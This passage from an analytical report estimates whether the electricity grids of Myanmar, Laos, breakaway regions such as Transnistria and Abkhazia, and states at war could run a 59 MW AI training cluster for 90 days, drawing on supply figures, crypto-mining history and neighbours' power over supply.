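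The cut did not close the compounds. Many had diesel generators, and some had relied on them since Thailand stopped supplying two areas near Myawaddy in 2023. Within weeks, local militias released about 7,000 people from the compounds, but it is unclear how much the loss of power contributed, because China was also pressing for action after traffickers took a Chinese actor to Myawaddy in January 2025. Later that year, satellite images showed new buildings going up at several compounds. Ordinary residents also lost power, and Tachileik reportedly turned to Laos for a replacement supply.

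A training cluster would have been much easier to stop than laptops and phones, which need little electricity. A 20 MW cluster running on diesel would burn about 120,000 liters a day, and Thailand was blocking fuel too. The power cut took effect at once, cost Thailand little and didn't require agreement from anyone across the border. A country that supplies electricity to a neighboring area can therefore turn off computers there, even though the area may be beyond the reach of its own government. The five Thai connections combined also could not have supplied the 36 MW that the example run needs on GB200s.

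For estimating what a developer could run in Myanmar, the most useful figures are these:

| Measure | Figure | Date or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 2,200 to 2,500 MW | Calculated from ministry data, 2026 |
| Peak output | 3,400 to 3,600 MW | January to March 2026 |
| Largest single plant (Yeywa) | 790 MW installed, about 320 to 470 MW delivered | 2024 |
| Thai supply to border towns | About 20 MW in total | Until February 2025 |
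| Chinese supply to armed-group areas | Total unknown, perhaps 7 to 24 MW per line | Estimated from voltage |
| Hours of supply, Yangon | 16 a day on paper | October 2026 |
| Hours of supply, Ayeyarwady Region | 6 a day on paper, sometimes under 1 | October 2026 |
| Hours of supply, favored businesses | Up to 24 a day | November 2026 |

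## How much power could Laos supply?

Laos could probably supply the 59 MW example cluster all year, though it might have to import some power in the dry season. For a time its grid supplied about 500 MW to cryptocurrency miners, who worked at many sites and made the dry-season shortages worse. The country generates more than three times as much electricity as it uses, but it exports most of that electricity, much of it on lines that Lao customers cannot draw power from.

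Unlike Myanmar, Laos is a functioning state. A one-party government controls the territory, the economy grew by 4.8 percent in 2025 according to the World Bank (2026), and one state utility, Electricité du Laos (EDL), supplies nearly all domestic customers. EDL would bill any large data center on the grid, so the government would know about it. Laos is therefore a better example of a weak grid than of an absent government.

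### Two separate power systems

Laos had 12,300 MW of installed capacity in 2025 and exported 40,800 GWh that year, according to Water Power Magazine, which draws on research by the firm GlobalData. The same figures imply total generation of about 55,700 GWh, so Laos exported about 73 percent of its output. The Straits Times' *Lights out in Laos as electricity exports surge* (2026) gives two other estimates of the exported share, about two thirds in 2023 from the World Bank and around 80 percent now from a former technical expert at EDL.

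Laos also buys electricity. It spent more than $177 million on seasonal imports in 2024, according to the International Trade Administration's *Laos Country Commercial Guide*. *A Resilient Power System and Power Market in Lao PDR* (Yogo and Sudo, 2024) attributes this to a transmission network split into two parts that are not connected inside the country. One part serves Lao customers, and the other carries power from export plants directly to the buyer's grid. Monsoon, a large wind farm in the south, sends all its electricity to Vietnam this way, and the former EDL expert said none of it is supplied locally.

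The domestic grid has much less capacity than the national total. In August 2026 EDL reported 110 plants on its grid with an installed capacity of 5,075 MW and a maximum actual output of 2,674 MW (KPL's *EDL Reviews First-Half 2026 Performance, Sets Priorities for Year-End* (2026); KPL is the state news agency).

| Measure | Whole country | Domestic grid |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 12,300 MW (2025) | 5,075 MW (August 2026) |
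| Average power | 6,360 MW generated (2025) | 1,900 MW sold (January to June 2026) |
| The 59 MW cluster as a share of average power | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The 1,900 MW includes some power that EDL itself sold abroad, so Lao customers used less than that.

Domestic demand peaked at about 1,800 MW in 2022, on August 4. Consumption was about 10,500 GWh that year and 13,762 GWh in 2024, according to Kyophilavong's *Securing Affordable Energy for the Growing Industrial, Commercial, and Residential Sectors* (2024). If peak demand grew at the same rate, it was about 2,400 MW in 2024. The Pulitzer Center's *The Lights Dim on Laos’ Brief Bitcoin Dream* (2025) reports that consumption grew faster, by 45 percent in two years, which would put the peak at about 2,600 MW. Government planners had expected it to reach only 2,541 MW by 2030. EDL's figure of 2,674 MW is already higher than that, but it measures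 the power that plants delivered, including for export, rather than domestic demand.

### Too much water, then too little

Hydropower made up 94 percent of the domestic grid's installed capacity in 2021, and many of its dams cannot store water from one season to the next. In August and September 2022, the domestic plants could generate about 1,800 GWh a month, an average of roughly 2,450 MW. From December to May, they could generate only 800 to 900 GWh a month, or about 1,100 to 1,200 MW. Three dams that EDL runs, with a combined rating of 279 MW, generated 145 GWh in the first half of 2026, an average of 33 MW, or 12 percent of their rating.

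In the wet months of 2022, domestic plants could generate 800 to 900 GWh a month more than Lao customers used. The lines to Thailand could carry only about 600 GWh a month of this, so 200 to 300 GWh a month had no buyer. A steady load of 270 to 410 MW could have run on that surplus. But by 2024, average domestic consumption had grown by about 370 MW, enough to use up most of it. EDL has since added plants, but nobody has published a newer estimate of the surplus.

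In the dry months of 2022, domestic generation roughly matched demand, but Laos still had to import power. Much of its power was generated in the north, and the 230 kV line from there to the capital, Vientiane, could not carry it all without becoming unstable, so EDL bought the shortfall from Thailand. EDL and the Thai utility trade at similar prices as long as imports and exports balance over the year, but Laos pays more for any imports beyond what it exports. A cluster near Vientiane that ran through the dry season would add to these more expensive imports.

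Export dams have much steadier output. Some, such as Nam Theun 2, have large reservoirs, and Xayaburi is on the Mekong, which keeps flowing in the dry season. Most of the plants best suited to a training run therefore already have a foreign buyer. Vietnam imported 2,920 GWh from Laos in the first quarter of 2026, during the dry season. This was an average of about 1,350 MW, and nearly 120 percent more than a year earlier (The Laotian Times, *Lao Electricity Exports to Vietnam Surge as Regional Energy Trade Expands*, 2026).

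Power cuts in Vientiane would delay a training run slightly but not prevent it. A health clinic worker there told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that outages came two or three times a week, usually with notice. Besides the hours without power, a training run would lose about 4 percent of its running time to sudden cuts at that rate, or under 1 percent if the cuts were announced. Many of the city's outages also start in old transformers and street wiring, which a large data center would bypass by connecting to a high-voltage line.

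Suddenly losing the cluster should not endanger the grid either. The cautious limit of 8 percent for a single load is about 210 MW when domestic plants run at maximum output, and roughly 90 to 100 MW on an average dry-season day. The real limit depends on location, because Laos divides its domestic grid into sections to avoid connecting its neighbors' grids to each other. A section that shares its frequency with Thailand can take a larger load than an isolated one.

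### The cryptocurrency boom

Cryptocurrency miners run specialized computers day and night to process transactions and earn new coins. China banned mining in September 2021, and within days Laos started a pilot program to attract the miners who had to leave. The prime minister's office authorized power sales to six companies. Chanthaboun Soukaloun, the deputy energy minister, said the energy ministry had suggested it because the country had more electricity than it could use.

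Miners got cheaper power in the rainy season, tax-free imports of machines and free use of the transmission lines. A license cost about $500,000, and the tax was $1 million for every 10 MW of consumption, on top of the electricity bill. The government predicted revenue of about $180 million for 2022.

Soukaloun told Reuters in October 2025 that the miners' demand peaked at 500 MW in 2021 and 2022 (The Star's *Laos plans to pull plug on crypto miners by early 2026*). Those dates are doubtful, because the program had barely begun in 2021 and an EDL adviser, Somboun Sangxayarath, still put mining at over a third of Lao power demand in May 2024 (South China Morning Post's *Crypto mining, erratic rain spark power outages* (2024)). A third of 2024 consumption averaged about 520 MW, so mining was probably still near its peak that year.

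Running 500 MW all year takes 4,380 GWh. That equals 32 percent of Laos's domestic consumption in 2024, but less than a tenth of what the country generated that year. The Pulitzer Center's figure of over a third of total output therefore cannot be right.

In the dry season, the surplus disappeared but the miners kept running. Sangxayarath said that EDL had been a net importer since 2021 and needed up to 600 MW of extra capacity at peak times, which had more than doubled its costs. That extra capacity is close to the miners' whole load. Unusually hot weather in 2023 and 2024 also contributed to the shortage by raising other demand while hydropower output fell.

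Many miners also failed to pay. Bitcoin lost more than 60 percent of its value in 2022, and companies owed about $20 million, half of which the government forgave. A developer training a model would have a different source of income, but a utility in debt might reasonably ask for payment in advance.

### Did the supply end?

Laos has announced an end to cryptocurrency mining more than once. On August 24, 2023, after a drought, EDL gave notice that it would stop supplying miners (Bao Binh Duong's *Laos stops power supply to cryptocurrency mining businesses* (2023)). According to Sangxayarath, the order covered only projects that had not yet started and was still in force in May 2024, when mining used over a third of the power. In August 2025 the technology ministry reaffirmed plans to expand mining. Two months later Soukaloun said miners were down to 150 MW and their supply "might stop" entirely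 by the end of March 2026. He had planned to end it in 2025 but let it continue because heavy rain had raised hydropower output.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that EDL cut off the last miners in 2026. KPL's account of EDL's half-year review in August does not mention them. AFP's report on the blackouts in September blamed exports and an aging grid, which suggests that mining was no longer a major strain, but miners could still be using a few dozen megawatts. The reduction from 500 to 150 MW is better established, and it shows that the government can take power from a computing industry when it wants it for something else. A developer could lose power in the same way during a training run.

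### Many sites, not one

The miners' combined peak load was 500 MW. Nobody has published a list of their sites and sizes, but the number of companies gives a rough average. It would be 83 MW per company for the original six, or 33 MW for the fifteen licensed companies the Pulitzer Center counts. Individual sites may have been smaller, since some companies may have had several.

The Pulitzer Center's reporters found mining farms in Vientiane and in the southern provinces of Champasak and Attapeu. The Attapeu farm claimed to have 6,000 machines. If each used about 3.5 kW, which is typical of recent bitcoin machines, the farm would draw about 21 MW, a little over half of what the GB200 version of the example cluster needs. EDL's 86 high-voltage substations have an average capacity of 107 MVA, much of it already in use, so a site of several hundred megawatts would need new equipment.

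Mining is also easier for a grid to supply than training. Mining machines work independently, so their power use does not rise and fall together. If the power fails, the miner loses income for those hours but no earlier work, and an operator short of power can switch off some machines without stopping the rest. The mining boom shows that Laos could deliver the energy a large training run needs, but not that any single site had steady power for 90 days.

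Location also affected how much harm the mines did. Keith Barney of the Australian National University told the Pulitzer Center that parts of northern Laos still had surplus power that the grid could not carry to Vientiane, while mines near Vientiane or the southern city of Pakse were much more likely to force EDL to import. The north would also be the better place for a data center, at least in the wet months, but that could change if better lines give northern surpluses more buyers. EDL expects to finish a new high-voltage ring around Vientiane by the end of 2026, and China and Laos are building a 500 kV link that could move up to 1,500 MW in either direction (I-TRACK Foundation's *Country Assessment Report Laos* (2026)).

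### Plans for AI data centers

Soukaloun wants to give the miners' power to businesses that contribute more to the economy, and he named AI data centers, metal refining and electric vehicles. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 also lists data centers and AI among its priorities, according to Reccessary's *Laos bets on AI, data centers and clean energy*.

So far Laos has only preliminary agreements on AI and data centers. In June 2025 the National Data Center signed a memorandum with Silicon Tech Park (Lao) for a pilot AI center and a study of an AI zone of more than 150 hectares in the Vientiane area (KPL's *Laos Moves Toward AI Future with Green-Powered Infrastructure Project*). The same month another company began a six-month study for a national data center (The Star's *Laos explores national data centre development to drive digital transformation* (2025)). A third agreement, with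 Menas Capital of the United Arab Emirates, is for a regional digital and AI center (Vientiane Times (2026)). None of the announcements includes a size in megawatts or an opening date. The AI zone would be in the part of the country where dry-season power is hardest to get.

Price would be less of a problem than in Myanmar. The highest listed high-voltage rate for special economic zones is 1,411 kip per kilowatt-hour, roughly 6 U.S. cents. At that rate, the example run's 96 GWh would cost about $6 million, compared with $42 million in Myanmar. EDL might lose money on the sale in the dry season. In the wet season it could gain, because many of its contracts with dam owners are "take-or-pay", meaning it must pay for the power even if it has no customer for it.

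The most promising new source is Nam Ngum 3, a 480 MW dam that EDL owns. It was almost 97 percent complete in August 2026 and should be in full commercial operation in 2027. A 59 MW cluster would take about an eighth of the dam's rated output, though the dam will deliver less than its rating for much of the year. Others also want EDL's power. In late 2026, EDL and a Lao partner signed a memorandum with the Singaporean company Tuas Power on selling it up to 500 MW for 5 to 15 years (Enerdata's *Tuas Power explores 500 MW/year electricity import agreement from Lao PDR* (2026)), an amount equal to the miners' peak load.

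The government could also reserve 20 to 30 percent of new capacity for cheap domestic power and put heavy users near the plants, a plan described in Smart City Korea's *Laos' New Energy Strategy and Opportunities for Korean Companies* (2025). Dams under construction in early 2026 had a combined capacity of 3,657 MW. Applying the plan to all of them would reserve about 730 to 1,100 MW, but much of that capacity is probably already committed, because developers normally sign a contract with a buyer before they borrow.

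### Redirecting an export dam

The example cluster would need only about 1.3 percent of Laos's average power exports. Seizing that power would still be hard, because export plants normally have foreign owners, long-term contracts and lines that run only to the buyer.

Private companies finance and build most of these plants, run them for a set period and then hand them to the government. They repay their loans with income from the contract with the foreign buyer. The owner of the Monsoon wind farm borrowed $692 million in a package led by the Asian Development Bank and has a 25-year contract with Vietnam. If the government diverted the power, the owner could lose that income and default on its loans, and developers would find it harder to borrow for the next project. The IMF describes Laos's external debt as high and its reserves as low, so the country could not easily absorb the damage.

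A unit of the state-owned Power Construction Corporation of China is seeking $555 million from EDL in arbitration over unpaid dues from a $2.73 billion hydropower project. Soukaloun attributed the debt to a mismatch between projected and actual demand.

Laos would also have to build a connection to bring an export dam's power onto the domestic grid, and probably strengthen the lines beyond it. China would have a say in this because it holds a 90 percent stake in transmission assets and a 25-year concession to manage them, according to Switchgear Magazine. A data center beside the dam would avoid most of the new lines and could stay synchronized with the buyer's much larger grid. But if the buyer disconnected the line in protest, the data center would become nearly the whole load on the dam's turbines, far more than they could safely lose at once.

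Thailand could retaliate in several ways. It paid more than $2.3 billion for Lao electricity in 2025, it sells Laos fuel worth $1.5 to $1.8 billion a year, and Thai investors have stakes in 16 operating power projects totalling 7,689 MW (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Laos’ Electricity Exports Grow as Regional Energy Demand Accelerates*, 2026). It also supplies most of the power Laos imports in the dry season. Cutting off electricity and fuel to Laos, as Thailand did to Myanmar's border towns, would put Thailand's own supply at risk, so a dispute over 59 MW would more likely lead to withheld payments or a lawsuit than to an embargo.

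Buying the power back would be much simpler than taking it. In 2024 Laos earned an average of about 7 cents per exported kilowatt-hour, so the electricity for the example run would have brought in less than $7 million. A developer spending over $100 million on chips could offer the buyer and the dam's owner several times that export revenue to release a small share of the power. But Thailand or Vietnam would then know about the data center and could refuse.

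Laos could use the exported power at home without the buyer's consent if it waited for the export contracts to end. The contracts for two dams, Houay Ho and Nam Theun 2, end in 2029 and 2035. In *Power Shift*, Vilaida, Chithtanousone and colleagues (2025) expect about 5,642 MW of hydropower to pass to the state between 2029 and 2050. Taking the dams over instead of renewing some of the contracts would require about $800 million more for transmission. Laos would also have a strong reason to keep exporting, because in their model ending the contracts raises net export revenue by about 45 percent, to a total of roughly $12 billion by 2055.

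## What can the grids of breakaway regions carry?

Transnistria and Abkhazia each have access to a power plant with many times the capacity needed for the 59 MW example cluster, but neither region could run the cluster for 90 days unless outsiders allowed it. Somaliland runs its own power supply, but it is too small for the cluster. South Ossetia gets nearly all its electricity from Russia, and Northern Cyprus relies on oil-fired plants that burn imported fuel and have difficulty meeting peak summer demand.

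### Transnistria's oversized plant

Transnistria is a strip of Moldova along the Ukrainian border, with about 300,000 people and a Russian-backed separatist government. Its Cuciurgan power plant, also called MGRES, belongs to the Russian company Inter RAO. *Energy sources*, a list from Moldova's grid operator Moldelectrica, gives the plant an installed capacity of 2,520 MW, of which 1,720 MW is available. A hydropower plant at Dubăsari adds 48 MW. The region's maximum load in January 2025 was only 219 MW.

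The Soviet Union built Cuciurgan to supply a much wider area than Transnistria, and the plant did so until 2025. It sold 3,445 GWh to the rest of Moldova in 2021, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Kuchurgan power station*, or 393 MW on average. The gas was effectively free because Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, added the cost to a debt of around $7 billion that Transnistria was unlikely ever to pay, as Barnett explains in RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom* (2024).

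Russian gas stopped flowing on January 1, 2025, because Ukraine had refused to extend its transit agreement and Russia would not use another route unless Moldova paid a disputed debt. The plant switched to coal, with enough in stock for about 50 days (*Moldova* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW). The Moscow Times' *Everything Depends on Moscow* (2025) put the plant's output at 150 MW, about a seventeenth of its installed capacity. That was also well below the 800 MW that Moldelectrica lists as the available capacity of the units that can burn coal.

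Moldova's energy ministry said that Cuciurgan and Dubăsari together could produce at most 154 MW, 30 percent less than the maximum load (Ukrainian News Agency's *Power system in Transnistria may completely fail*). The operator disconnected street lights, water systems and industrial zones, and cut off households from noon to 4 p.m. and from 8 p.m. to midnight. From January 10 there was one five-hour cut a day. On January 25 the region used 4,422 MWh, according to the Government of Moldova's *Government crisis cell* (2025). That is an average of 184 MW, more than the ministry's stated maximum. The shorter cuts suggest that output had risen.

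At 184 MW, the example cluster would take almost a third of the region's electricity.

### Who pays for the gas now

In early February 2025, the European Union paid for emergency gas for households, hospitals, schools and power plants. Under a more lasting arrangement that began later that month, the Hungarian company MET brings gas to the Moldovan border, and firms registered in Dubai and linked to Moscow pay for it. When they pay on time, Transnistria gets about 3 million cubic meters a day, compared with 5.7 million before 2025 (OSW's *Transnistrian gas crisis as Moscow’s political tool* (2025)). Moldova's energy ministry gave a similar figure, 2.5 to 3 million, in August 2026, when a power shortage had revived talk of buying electricity from Cuciurgan. The ministry replied that the old low price had depended on gas nobody paid for (PRO TV Chișinău's *De ce Moldova nu revine la energia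 de la Cuciurgan?* (2026)).

How much electricity can that gas produce? Sergiu Tofilat, an energy expert, calculated in 2019 that the plant would burn 398.2 million cubic meters to generate 1,314 GWh, or about 0.3 cubic meters per kilowatt-hour. By that ratio:

- Running all 1,720 MW of available capacity would take 12.5 million cubic meters a day, over four times what the region gets.
- Supplying Moldova at the 2021 rate would take about 2.9 million a day, close to the amount the region has lost.
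- Running the 59 MW cluster would take 0.43 million a day, or 14 percent of the region's gas when deliveries are normal.

The plant still has well over 1,000 MW of idle generating capacity but no longer has spare fuel to run it. A training cluster would have to take gas from factories and homes that are already short of it.

Deliveries are also unreliable. In October 2025 they were disrupted for two weeks while one Dubai firm replaced another as paying agent. In November 2025 they fell by about a third, the plant switched to coal, and the steelworks at Rîbnița and a large textile factory shut down. The plant switched to coal again on February 5, 2026, and the next day an emergency shutdown of its boilers blacked out part of the region for about an hour, according to Radio Moldova.

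The latest disruption began on November 13, 2026, when the plant switched to coal for another week after gas deliveries had again dropped by about a third. On November 23 Sergei Obolonik, the region's economy minister, said that the plant was back on gas and that the situation was tense but under control, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Four days later it was burning coal again, and nobody had explained why (PRO TV Chișinău's *MGRES a trecut din nou pe cărbune* (2026)).

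Coal is a poor backup for a 90-day run. The stock in January 2025 would have lasted little more than half that long, and Global Energy Monitor reports that the plant can apparently burn only coal from Ukraine's Donetsk region, a war zone. Stored gas would help more. Moldova's energy regulator ordered the gas company Moldovagaz to set aside nearly 136 million cubic meters for Transnistria by November 1, 2026, more than 2.5 times the previous winter's reserve (Urușciuc, in *„O pernă de siguranță” de gaze mai mare pentru regiunea transnistreană*). This reserve would replace normal deliveries for about 45 days. Generating the example run's 96 GWh would burn about a fifth of it, and a Moldovan regulator would be unlikely to approve that use.

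Moldova also has less reason than before to keep the Cuciurgan plant running. The plant used to supply as much as 80 percent of the electricity in government-controlled Moldova, and much of the power Moldova imported from Romania passed through its switchyard. When Moldova lost the plant's supply on January 1, 2025, it was about 600 MW short and turned to Romania for the difference. On November 8, 2026, it switched on a 400 kV line from the south of the country to the capital that avoids Transnistria and can carry more than half of peak demand (The Insider's *Moldova opens new power line to Romania bypassing breakaway Transnistria* (2026)). Each side could once black out the other, but Transnistria has now lost most of that power over Moldova, while its gas still has to cross Moldovan territory.

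### Mining in Transnistria

Transnistria legalized cryptocurrency mining in January 2018 and set up a state company, Tehnopark, to sell miners electricity. *The Cryptorepublic* (Gulca and Necșuțu, 2019) reports a price of 4.3 U.S. cents per kilowatt-hour, falling to 3.8 for the largest buyers. An official told the reporters that the region had 700 to 900 MW to spare.

Very little of that was sold. Tehnopark's director put the mining load at 3.7 MW in October 2018, and the region's prime minister put it at 5 to 7 MW that December, when he was planning for 100 MW. (The article gives these figures in "MWh", but they only make sense as megawatts.) One company, Goweb, advertised 40 MW on its website.

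Goweb's figure looks inflated. The company's known contract, from January 2018, was for $8.7 million of equipment. A common bitcoin machine then cost roughly $2,000 to $2,500 and drew about 1.4 kW, so the contract would have bought machines drawing 5 or 6 MW in total, much closer to the official figure. The load may have grown later. *How separatists in breakaway regions mine cryptocurrencies* (Gulca, Necșuțu and colleagues, 2021) reports that domestic electricity use rose by 20 percent from 2018 to 2020, citing the power plant. If use reached about 184 MW, the increase was around 30 MW, which is an upper limit for mining because other customers could account for some of it.

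Transnistria's miners lost their supply within a month of the gas cutoff. On January 31, 2025, the prime minister banned the sale of electricity to them (IPN, *Cryptocurrency farms banned in Transnistrian region*), and the local parliament then repealed the 2018 law under an emergency procedure (Mihalache, *Break-away Transnistrian region halts crypto mining amid energy crisis*). Moldova had insisted that gas bought with European money should not power crypto farms. The Government of Moldova reported that its experts inspected Tehnopark and several factories on February 3 and 4 and found that they complied with the limits on gas use. Laos took years to wind down its miners, but Transnistria had little time to act because it was short of fuel.

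### Abkhazia and the Enguri dam

Abkhazia broke away from Georgia in the war of 1992–93 and depends on Russia for money and protection. Most of its electricity comes from the Enguri hydropower plant, which has five turbines with a combined capacity of about 1,300 MW. The dam and reservoir are on land that Georgia controls. A tunnel about 15 kilometers long carries water under the line of control to the turbines, which are on the Abkhaz side. Neither side can run the plant alone, and it is the only facility they have operated jointly since the war (Interfax (2026)).

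Under a long-standing understanding, Georgia gets 60 percent of the plant's electricity and Abkhazia gets 40 percent. Abkhazia's share would be 520 MW at full output, but the plant generates only around 3,500 GWh in a typical year, so the share averages about 160 MW. Abkhazia has recently used roughly 2,000 to 3,000 GWh a year, an average of 230 to 340 MW, which is a lot for about 245,000 people. It exceeds its share most in winter, and Georgia has generally tolerated this.

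The river is also lowest in winter, because the water upstream is frozen. Abkhaz households heat with electricity because it is so cheap, so demand peaks just as the reservoir empties. RUSI gives prices as low as half a U.S. cent per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the whole example run would cost about $480,000, compared with $42 million in Myanmar. In December 2024 the reservoir fell so low that the utility could provide power for less than three hours a day, until Russia began sending electricity as humanitarian aid later that month. Russia can supply Abkhazia over high-voltage lines and has done so in several winters.

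A 90-day run would be more likely to succeed between May and August, when melting snow fills the reservoir and heating demand is low. The cluster would then need about 5 percent of the plant's full output. Some of that power would otherwise go to Georgia, whose engineers help run the plant and would notice the diversion.

Supply is not secure in summer either. A fault at Enguri cut power to Abkhazia in late July 2026, and it was restored by the early hours of July 24 (RIA Novosti, 2026). The next day another fault blacked out the whole territory for part of the morning. On August 5 all of Georgia lost power at 8:10 p.m., as did every settlement in Abkhazia. Caucasian Knot's *Blackout in Georgia* (2026) calls this the third major incident in two weeks. Because the two grids run as one, Georgia's generators would help keep the grid stable if a cluster disconnected, but a grid collapse in Georgia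 also blacks out Abkhazia.

A training run would lose only about 3 percent of its time to three sudden power cuts in two weeks, plus the hours without power. The winter shortage would delay it far more, because a 90-day run with power for under three hours a day would take more than two years.

### Mining in Abkhazia

Miners came to Abkhazia around 2015 or 2016 for the same cheap electricity. The authorities have tried several times to stop them:

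- At the end of 2018 the utility disconnected 15 mining farms with a combined load of about 9 MW.
- In December 2020, during another winter shortage, the government banned mining, and it later extended the ban.
- In the autumn of 2024, as the outages grew worse, officials appealed to miners to switch off.

Enforcement has been weak. *Abkhazia’s "crypto curse"* describes a man who bought a mining machine for about $1,500 in the summer of 2024 and put it on his balcony. He ignored the appeal, telling himself that the machine used no more power than an oil heater. The interior minister complained that larger operators avoid a limit of 300 kilowatts per landowner by registering several owners for one farm, according to cryptonewz's *Abkhazia Crypto Miners ‘Burning Through Emergency Russian Power’*. KRDO, an American broadcaster, describes Abkhazia's illegal miners as part of a wider hunt for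 cheap electricity, and experts warn that this hunt can worsen shortages for local people.

The 9 MW from 2018 is the most reliable figure for the mining load, and it covers only the farms that the utility found. Later totals are guesses because mining is illegal and much of it happens in people's homes. If a home machine draws about 2 kilowatts, 10,000 of them would draw 20 MW. RUSI wrote in December 2024 that mining had fallen steeply since 2023, but the accounts from that winter show that many people were still mining. Perhaps the big farms closed and the small ones kept running.

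A training cluster could not hide across thousands of homes, and 59 MW is almost 200 times the legal limit for one landowner.

### Somaliland's private suppliers

Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and has governed itself since. War had destroyed much of the public electricity supply, so traders ran diesel generators and each sold power to a few streets. Some of these businesses merged into companies that serve most of a town, but no transmission network connects the towns. Many of the companies have added solar panels to save fuel.

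Somaliland's generating capacity is small and poorly measured. In the mid-2010s, installed capacity for all of Somalia, including Somaliland, was commonly estimated at a little over 100 MW. Somaliland alone may have about that much now. Peak demand in the capital, Hargeisa, is probably a few tens of megawatts, so the 59 MW cluster could need more power than the whole city. Customers in the larger towns can usually buy electricity around the clock, while some smaller places have it only in the evening.

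The cluster would be too large for any one supplier even if the fuel were free. Under the rough limits for a sudden loss of load, a company running 30 MVA of generators could safely host a single load of 2.4 to 4.8 MW. The true limit would be lower because diesel engines store less rotational energy than large turbines.

Electricity prices were around a dollar per kilowatt-hour in the early 2010s and have since fallen to perhaps half that in the main towns. At 50 cents, the example run's electricity would cost $48 million. Generating 59 MW from diesel takes about 350,000 liters a day. Solar panels could replace some of the diesel during the day, but a steady load would still need the diesel generators every night.

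Somaliland's electricity suppliers buy diesel that arrives by ship, mostly through the port of Berbera. Their costs rise and fall with the world oil price, but no single government pays for their fuel or controls a pipeline or power line they depend on.

### Does a large plant always come with a patron?

The figures for South Ossetia and Northern Cyprus are rougher than those for Transnistria.

| Region | Installed capacity (MW) | Use or peak demand (MW) | Hours of supply | Outside control |
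|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transnistria | 2,568 | 184 average, 219 peak (January 2025) | 16 a day in early January 2025, then 19 | Russia finances the gas, which crosses Moldova |
| Abkhazia | About 1,300 at Enguri, shared with Georgia | 230 to 340 average | Under 3 a day at worst (December 2024) | Georgia holds the dam, Russia covers winter shortages |
| Somaliland | Perhaps 100 | A few tens in Hargeisa | Up to 24 a day in large towns | Diesel from the open market |
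| South Ossetia | Almost none | A few tens at peak | Depends on the line from Russia | Russia supplies the power |
| Northern Cyprus | Around 400 | Over 300 in summer | Normally 24 a day, with cuts in shortages | Turkey provides finance and a Turkish company runs one main plant |

Among these five regions, every one with a large plant depends on an outside patron or neighbor, and Somaliland, the most independent, has the weakest grid apart from South Ossetia's. The history of the two large plants explains much of this. Soviet planners built Cuciurgan and Enguri where the fuel or water suited a much bigger system, and later conflicts left part of what each plant needed across a dividing line. A small territory could hardly have paid for either plant itself, and Somaliland inherited no comparable plant.

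Even a small grid can depend on a neighbouring country. South Ossetia, with some 50,000 people, relies on a power line from Russia across the Caucasus, much as the armed groups on Myanmar's northern border rely on China for electricity. The 59 MW cluster would probably need more power than all of South Ossetia uses at its winter peak.

Northern Cyprus is an intermediate case. Its grid is large enough to be relevant, and no cable connects it to Turkey, so Turkey could not cut off its power by opening a switch. But the government relies on Turkish money, and the Turkish company Aksa runs one of the two main plants. The grid has little spare capacity in summer. With 350 MVA of generators running, the limits for a single load are 28 to 56 MW, too low for the H100 version of the cluster unless the northern grid is synchronized with the larger one in the south of the island.

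Taiwan breaks the pattern. Only about a dozen governments recognize it, yet it controls its own grid, which supplies tens of gigawatts. It imports nearly all its fuel, but it buys from many countries and can pay for it. Taiwan is not a fragile state, and its wealth separates it from the other five.

A patron's control can also help a developer. Russia could stop a cluster in Transnistria by no longer paying for the region's gas, but it could also power one by paying for a little more. Barnett argues that Russian-linked cryptocurrency mining in Transnistria and Abkhazia very likely had the protection of the Kremlin, which valued the regions' cheap power and deniability. Much of his case rests on the business ties of the people involved. If he is right, a developer that Moscow wants in either region is the most likely to get 59 MW there.

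## What is left of the grids in states at war?

Syria, Libya, Sudan and Afghanistan each still have at least roughly 15 times the 59 MW that the example cluster needs, but none can meet its own demand. In South Sudan, Somalia and Haiti, the cluster could need as much power as the capital's whole grid supplies.

| Country | Installed capacity (MW) | Actual output (MW) | Peak demand (MW) | Hours of supply a day | State of the conflict |
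|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | Over 10,000 (early 2020s) | About 4,900 on average (2021) | Perhaps 8,000 to 9,000 (2023–24) | 14 or more around Tripoli (July 2026) | Little open war since 2020, two rival governments |
| Syria | Over 8,000 before the war | 3,500 (September 2026), probably less since | 6,500 to 7,000 (November 2026) | 18 to 20 in most provinces (September 2026), fewer since | Old government fell in December 2024, grid under repair |
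| Sudan | About 4,000 before the war | 1,100 (September 2026), less since | Perhaps 3,000 before the war | 6 to 8 in the worst areas (summer 2026) | War since April 2023 |
| Afghanistan | About 600 (early 2020s) | 200 to 300, plus 600 to 800 imported (early 2020s) | Over 1,500 (early 2020s) | A few in a Kabul winter, more in other seasons | Main war ended in August 2021 |
| Yemen | About 1,500 (2014) | Under 200 in Aden at times (2025) | 600 to 700 in Aden (2025) | About 4 in Aden, at times none (summer 2025) | Country divided, truce from April 2022 |
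| Haiti | Around 300 (early 2020s) | Perhaps 50 to 100 (2025) | Perhaps 500 (early 2020s) | Often none in Port-au-Prince (2025) | Gangs hold most of the capital |
| Somalia | Perhaps 200 to 350, with Somaliland (early 2020s) | A few tens in Mogadishu (early 2020s) | Little above output in Mogadishu | Up to 24 in Mogadishu, for those who can pay | Long insurgency |
| South Sudan | About 50 in Juba (2025) | About 30 (2025) | Unknown | Up to 24 in connected parts of Juba | Fighting grew again in 2025 |

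The last five rows are rounded estimates that could easily be off by half. In those countries much of the electricity comes from private generators, rooftop solar panels or neighboring states, and no single utility meters it all.

Major fighting has ended in both Afghanistan and Syria, but their grids have fared very differently. Foreign donors stopped paying for new lines and plants in Afghanistan after the Taliban took power, and the country still buys most of its electricity from Uzbekistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Iran. Uzbekistan cut its deliveries sharply in January 2023 because a cold spell had left it short of electricity too. Syria's electricity output has almost quadrupled in less than two years because money and fuel arrived when the major fighting ended.

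### How fighting took Sudan's power

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) have been at war since April 2023. Two officials in the electricity department told reporters that production had fallen from 4,400 MW before the war to 1,100 MW, according to ABC News' *Sudan's war-driven blackouts push residents toward solar power* (2026). The 4,400 MW figure is probably installed capacity, or something close to it, because Sudan generated roughly 16,000 to 17,000 GWh a year before the war, an average of about 1,900 MW. If the 1,100 MW is also an average, output fell by about 40 percent rather than the 75 percent implied by the officials' figures.

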